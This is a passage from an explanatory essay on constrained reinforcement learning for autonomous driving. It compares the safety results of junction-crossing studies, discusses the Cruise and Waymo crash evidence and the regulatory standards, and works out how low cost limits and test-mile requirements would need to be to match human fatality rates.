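Li, Yu and colleagues also tested FAC and found that its separate multiplier for each state was no safer than a single multiplier. FAC failed in 13.6% of ordinary crossings and 22.3% of crossings in dense traffic, compared with 12.4% and 23.1% for the Lagrangian method. FAC also ran out of time in 22% of ordinary crossings, compared with 13% for the Lagrangian method. In Safety Gym, by contrast, Ma and colleagues found that FAC policies had far fewer dangerous episodes than PPO-Lagrangian.

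A method that corrects actions much as Leng and colleagues do did better than both. It failed in 11.5% of ordinary crossings and succeeded in 88.5%, while the Lagrangian method succeeded in 74.5%. Not every correction helped. One that assumed that cost changes in proportion to the action failed in 22.5% of crossings, slightly more often than SAC with no constraint. Another switched to a backup policy whenever the risk passed a threshold, and it left the car stuck in 42% of crossings.

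Hu and colleagues handle danger in individual states differently, with a second multiplier that applies to the car's path over the next few steps. Rules about speed, heading and time to collision define which states are safe, and a network learns to predict whether the whole path will stay within them. If it won't, the multiplier rises. They report higher success rates than earlier methods in the MetaDrive simulator. However, the second multiplier is still one number for every state, so it is the same for a taxi in the city centre as on the ring road.

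### Were the Lagrangian baselines strong enough?

Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with, and a Lagrangian method depends heavily on how fast its multiplier can change. In the experiments of Li, Yu and colleagues, the baseline's multiplier started at zero and had a step size of 0.00001. Even with a constant excess of 1, five times the limit, the multiplier would need 100,000 standard updates to reach 1. FAC's step size was a tenth of the baseline's. Leng and colleagues started their baseline's multiplier at 1 and used a step size of 0.0001.

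These settings may have been adequate, since the number of updates also matters. But Spoor and colleagues found that a simple multiplier update could match the best fixed multiplier after long training, and neither junction study includes a comparable check. A fairer test would tune the multiplier's step size for each task and report whether the finished policy met its cost limit. Without that, the baseline could have a high collision rate simply because its multiplier rose too slowly.

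Rong and colleagues did not include a standard Lagrangian method. The closest competitor limits a "fear" cost that depends only on the present state, and it avoided collisions in 93.5% of episodes at the busiest junction, compared with 97.1% for Brain-SAD. Brain-SAD's fear signal also depends on the action. Several networks predict the next few steps, and the signal rises with the predicted collision risk and with the uncertainty of the predictions.

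Rong and colleagues' tests of Brain-SAD's components are more informative about the multiplier. At the second-busiest junction, the policy for ordinary traffic had 12 collisions in 450 episodes on its own, and 29 without its fear cost. Adding the emergency policy reduced the total only from 12 to 11. The learned fear cost therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in collisions. However, these were training episodes, not a separate test of a finished policy, so the results mix early attempts with later ones.

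### What the comparison can bear

The rows of the first table can't be ranked against one another. Leng and colleagues found a collision rate of 4.3% for unconstrained SAC with an attention network. Li, Yu and colleagues, an overlapping team, used the same simulator and found a failure rate of 21.1% for SAC with a network comparable to their own, which was developed from the one in the earlier study. The second study had a different reward, different traffic and a broader definition of failure, and together these changes made a bigger difference than most of the safety methods did.

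Within a single study, the largest differences are more reliable. Leng and colleagues tested 1,500 episodes per method, and chance can hardly explain a drop from 12.6% to 1.6%. The small number of training runs is a greater concern, because one poor run can change an average of three or five runs. In Li, Yu and colleagues' experiments, the failure rate of unconstrained SAC had a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points, which was larger than the difference between its average failure rate and the Lagrangian method's.

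The simulated traffic is also much simpler than real traffic. In the two Tongji studies, the other drivers look two seconds ahead and give way according to fixed priorities. The policies receive exact positions and speeds from the simulator, so none of these experiments tests how they handle perception errors. Li, Yu and colleagues did test their car in an unfamiliar scene, where three crashed vehicles blocked a left turn. The car's uncertainty rose, and it slowed down and steered around them. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single unfamiliar scene.

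None of the studies tests learning from collisions as rare as those that concerned Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. At these junctions, policies with no safety constraint failed in about 4% to 35% of test episodes, and the cost functions also respond to near misses and predicted collisions, so a multiplier has plenty of information to work with. The experiments show that constraints and filters can reduce a very high collision rate to a few per cent, but not whether they can reduce a rate of one in 10,000 to one in a million.

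The tests would be far too small to measure collision rates as low as one in a million. The lowest rate for any manoeuvre at the junctions was 0.4%, from two collisions in 500 right-turn episodes. That is consistent with a true rate between about 0.05% and 1.4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million episodes without a collision. At 25 seconds each, that is about 2.4 years of continuous driving. A simulator could run that many episodes, but the result would apply only to simulated drivers.

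### Reinforcement learning at driverless-car companies

Several companies have described learned driving systems, but their accounts do not show whether cars on the road use Lagrangian methods. Mobileye's 2016 design combines reinforcement learning with fixed rules, and Waymo's design adds a separate checking layer to a learned model. Hu and colleagues mention an experiment in which Kendall and colleagues, of the British company Wayve, trained a real car to drive in simple surroundings. They used deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm that in its standard form maximises reward without a cost limit.

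The closest link between a company and a Lagrangian method in these studies is Long Chen, who co-wrote the paper by Hu and colleagues and also works for Waytous, which develops driverless mining trucks. The experiments took place in a simulator, so they don't show that any Waytous vehicle uses the method. Companies don't have to publish how they train their planners, so a planner could include a learned multiplier without any public record.

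## What failure rate is acceptable in a driverless car?

Chen and colleagues rejected average-cost limits for driving because they regard a single collision as unacceptable. Regulators and insurers usually judge drivers by rates instead, such as crashes per million miles. Training with a limit d on average collisions makes sense only if some rate above zero is tolerable.

### Reasons to reject any failure

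Automated cars could halve the number of road deaths and still kill some people who would otherwise have lived, and other people's safety doesn't compensate those victims. The victims may also come from different groups. A drunk driver who crashes may hurt only himself, but an empty robotaxi can only hurt people outside it. Automated cars could therefore be unfair to pedestrians and cyclists even if they reduce total deaths.

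This objection supports separate limits for each group better than it supports a limit of zero, which no moving car on an ordinary street could meet. A designer could give collisions with pedestrians their own cost function and limit, so that fewer crashes between cars could not make up for more injured pedestrians.

Cars running the same software also tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas one human driver's misjudgment doesn't spread to other drivers. Suppose 10,000 cars share a fault that appears only in thick fog. Their crash rate may look excellent for months, until dozens of them crash on one foggy morning. The long-run average could still be acceptable, but the earlier crash rate would not have revealed the fault. However, one software update can remove the fault from all 10,000 cars, while human drivers can't all be corrected at once.

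Developers also have a commercial reason to fear a single crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that two crashes reduced public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

### Cruise's crash in October 2023

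On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres, which probably injured her further.

The first impact is weak evidence against the car, because a person thrown into its lane leaves very little time to stop. The dragging was the car's error. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its usual routine of leaving the traffic lane. Every Cruise car had the same routine, so the company recalled the software in all 950 of them. The fault was rare enough that testing could easily miss it. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened again once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

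Cruise's dealings with regulators were a separate failure. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the state believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, announced a settlement with Cruise over its failure to report the crash fully. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

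The case therefore can't show what would have happened to a company that had reported the same crash openly. In 2026 US investigators opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that had struck a nine-year-old in a school zone. Waymo's service continued, but the child's injuries were minor. The incomplete reports would also have been a serious problem under a rate standard, since a regulator can't check a crash rate if companies leave out important facts.

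### Reasons to accept a rate

Human drivers also kill people. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record. Smart Cities Dive reports that he wants regulators and the public to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by one incident or a viral video.

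Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, modelled US road deaths over several decades under two kinds of policy. One allows automated cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing sales earlier saved more lives in nearly all short-term scenarios. Over the long term, waiting never clearly saved more lives, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

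Part of this loss is easy to calculate. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, roughly the US figure, and automated cars that are 10% safer could take over a tenth of all driving. They would prevent about 400 deaths a year, so a ten-year delay would lead to about 4,000 more deaths. Most of the larger losses in the model come from its assumption that cars improve as they gain experience on the road. A delay would lead to fewer extra deaths if developers could make the same improvements in simulators or supervised test drives. A public backlash after early deaths could also slow the adoption that the benefits depend on.

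### Waymo's crash rate

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published the study by Teoh and colleagues in July 2026. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The main difficulty was that companies and people report crashes differently. Companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. People leave around half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

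Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 company records covering 977 incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off or involved no real crash, as well as two with incomplete accounts. They read the company's account of each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

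Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives an overall human rate of 3.84 and a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities explains almost none of the difference.

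The results varied by city and type of crash:

| Comparison | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3% higher |
| Crashes with nonfatal injuries | 14 | 81% lower |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher |

The Austin and cyclist figures come from too few crashes to be reliable. For cyclists, the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. The overall result therefore doesn't show whether cyclists are any safer, which matters to anyone who thinks each group needs its own limit. The injury figure makes Waymo's driving look somewhat safer than it is, because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt.

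Deciding which crashes a person would have reported is subjective, though counting every "maybe" against Waymo makes the estimate more cautious. Where the cars drove is a bigger source of uncertainty. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo may have driven more on slow streets. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because they lacked mileage figures for each speed limit. They also compared Waymo's service areas with larger urban areas, such as San Francisco's, which includes Oakland.

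The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, and Teoh and colleagues stress that a lower crash rate than this group's doesn't make a car "safe". The result also applies only to Waymo. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes of similar severity, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. The study also measures complete cars, including their sensors, software checks and remote assistance, so it doesn't test a training method.

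### What the rules require

Britain, China and the United Nations have all chosen a good human driver as the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without these cars.

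China's first compulsory safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it covers Level 3 cars, which can ask a human to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no human driver under specified conditions. Manufacturers must test them in simulation, on test tracks and on roads. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a car must perform at least as safely as a competent, attentive human driver and pose no unreasonable risk to other road users. Inspectors review the company's safety management and its file of evidence, and independent testers then check the car. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes a separate government plan that aims for automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers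 by 2030.

The UN rules take a similar approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved them in June 2026. They consist of a global technical regulation, which gives countries a common model for their own laws, and draft UN Regulation No. 185, which would let participating countries recognise each other's approvals. The draft regulation was still pending in December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do.

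Neither part sets a maximum crash rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the global regulation relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. Manufacturers also have some freedom to decide what a competent and careful driver would do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a British proposal for guidance, asks them to explain how they apply this idea but does not recommend any one method. The options it mentions are comparing the car with a reference driver and assessing the car's behaviour.

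The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers may define their own criteria if they can show that no unreasonable risk remains. When the regulation was still a draft, the European Transport Safety Council objected that authorities, not manufacturers, should set the acceptable level of safety.

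Meeting a general safety standard doesn't excuse an individual crash. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court confirmed that victims can seek compensation from the manufacturer or seller when a defect in an automated car causes a crash. A draft Chinese traffic law would also let authorities suspend the use of a risky driving system or order a recall. These measures partly address the objection that safe trips can't make up for harm to a particular person, because the manufacturer is still accountable for that harm.

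### From a crash rate to a cost limit

A maximum crash rate has the same form as the limit in a CMDP, with a cost of 1 for each crash. The numbers are very different from those in benchmarks. The human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. For a five-mile trip, matching that rate means

d = 5 × 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

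Safety Gym allows 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, or 2.5%. If a car makes ten decisions per second and averages 25 miles per hour, 1,000 steps last 100 seconds and cover about 0.69 miles.

| Event with a cost of 1 | Rate | d for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe step in Safety Gym | 2.5% of steps | 25 |
| Police-reported crash, human drivers | 4.06 per million miles | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Crash with nonfatal injuries, human drivers | 1.49 per million miles | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
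| Fatal crash, human drivers | 2.2 per 100 million miles | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Death, EU indicative target | 1 per 10 million hours | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

Safety Gym's limit is about 1.6 billion times the one for fatal crashes. This doesn't make the benchmark's limit wrong, since knocking a simulated vase is much less serious than killing someone. But keeping cost near 25 doesn't show that an algorithm can keep it near 0.00000001.

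A car trained with the human fatality rate as its cost limit would use its whole allowance, by complementary slackness, and give up any extra safety that would slow it down. The Chinese and UN rules also forbid unreasonable risk, so a manufacturer that ignored a cheap way to prevent deaths could have trouble defending its car even if its overall fatality rate met the human standard.

Training can't supply the evidence for such a low limit. Most Safety Gym runs last 10 million steps, which would be about 278 hours or 7,000 miles for this car. At the human rate, the chance of a fatal crash in that distance is about 1 in 6,500, so the multiplier would almost certainly never receive a cost signal.

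### How many miles without a death?

Testing a finished car raises the same difficulty. If each mile carries a small probability p of a fatal crash, the probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This falls to 5% when np = ln 20, which is about 3. A tester who sees no events in n independent trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies it to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

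A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by completing 275 million miles without a death. If exactly one death occurred, the tester would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock estimate that showing a 20% improvement in the death rate would take about 11 billion miles. By a similar calculation, a 10% improvement would take roughly 50 billion. This is a practical problem for the policy Kalra and Groves favour, because before a car went on sale, nobody could confirm from deaths in test driving that it was 10% safer.

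Waymo's 50 million driverless miles in the IIHS study included no fatal crashes. By the rule of three, the fatal crash rate could still be as high as 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 2.2. A fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance. The study is therefore very weak evidence about deaths, although it is good evidence about ordinary crashes.

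Less serious crashes can help estimate the rate of fatal ones, if we assume that the ratio between them is the same for automated cars as for human drivers. Human drivers in the study had one fatal crash for every 184 police-reported ones. At that ratio, Waymo's 64 crashes would imply a fatal crash rate of about 0.7 per 100 million miles, less than a third of the human rate. But an automated car may crash in different ways, and a fault like the one in Cruise's software could make a minor collision much worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected to predicting accidents from near misses for a similar reason.

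The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. A primal-dual algorithm changes the policy every round, and companies keep updating their software after deployment, so strictly speaking each new version needs its own miles. A developer can reuse older evidence only by arguing that the update did not make the car more dangerous. Simulated miles are only as reliable as the simulated traffic, so the UN rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible and to keep monitoring cars on the road. Much of the evidence about rare deaths will come from that monitoring, after passengers and pedestrians have taken on the risk.
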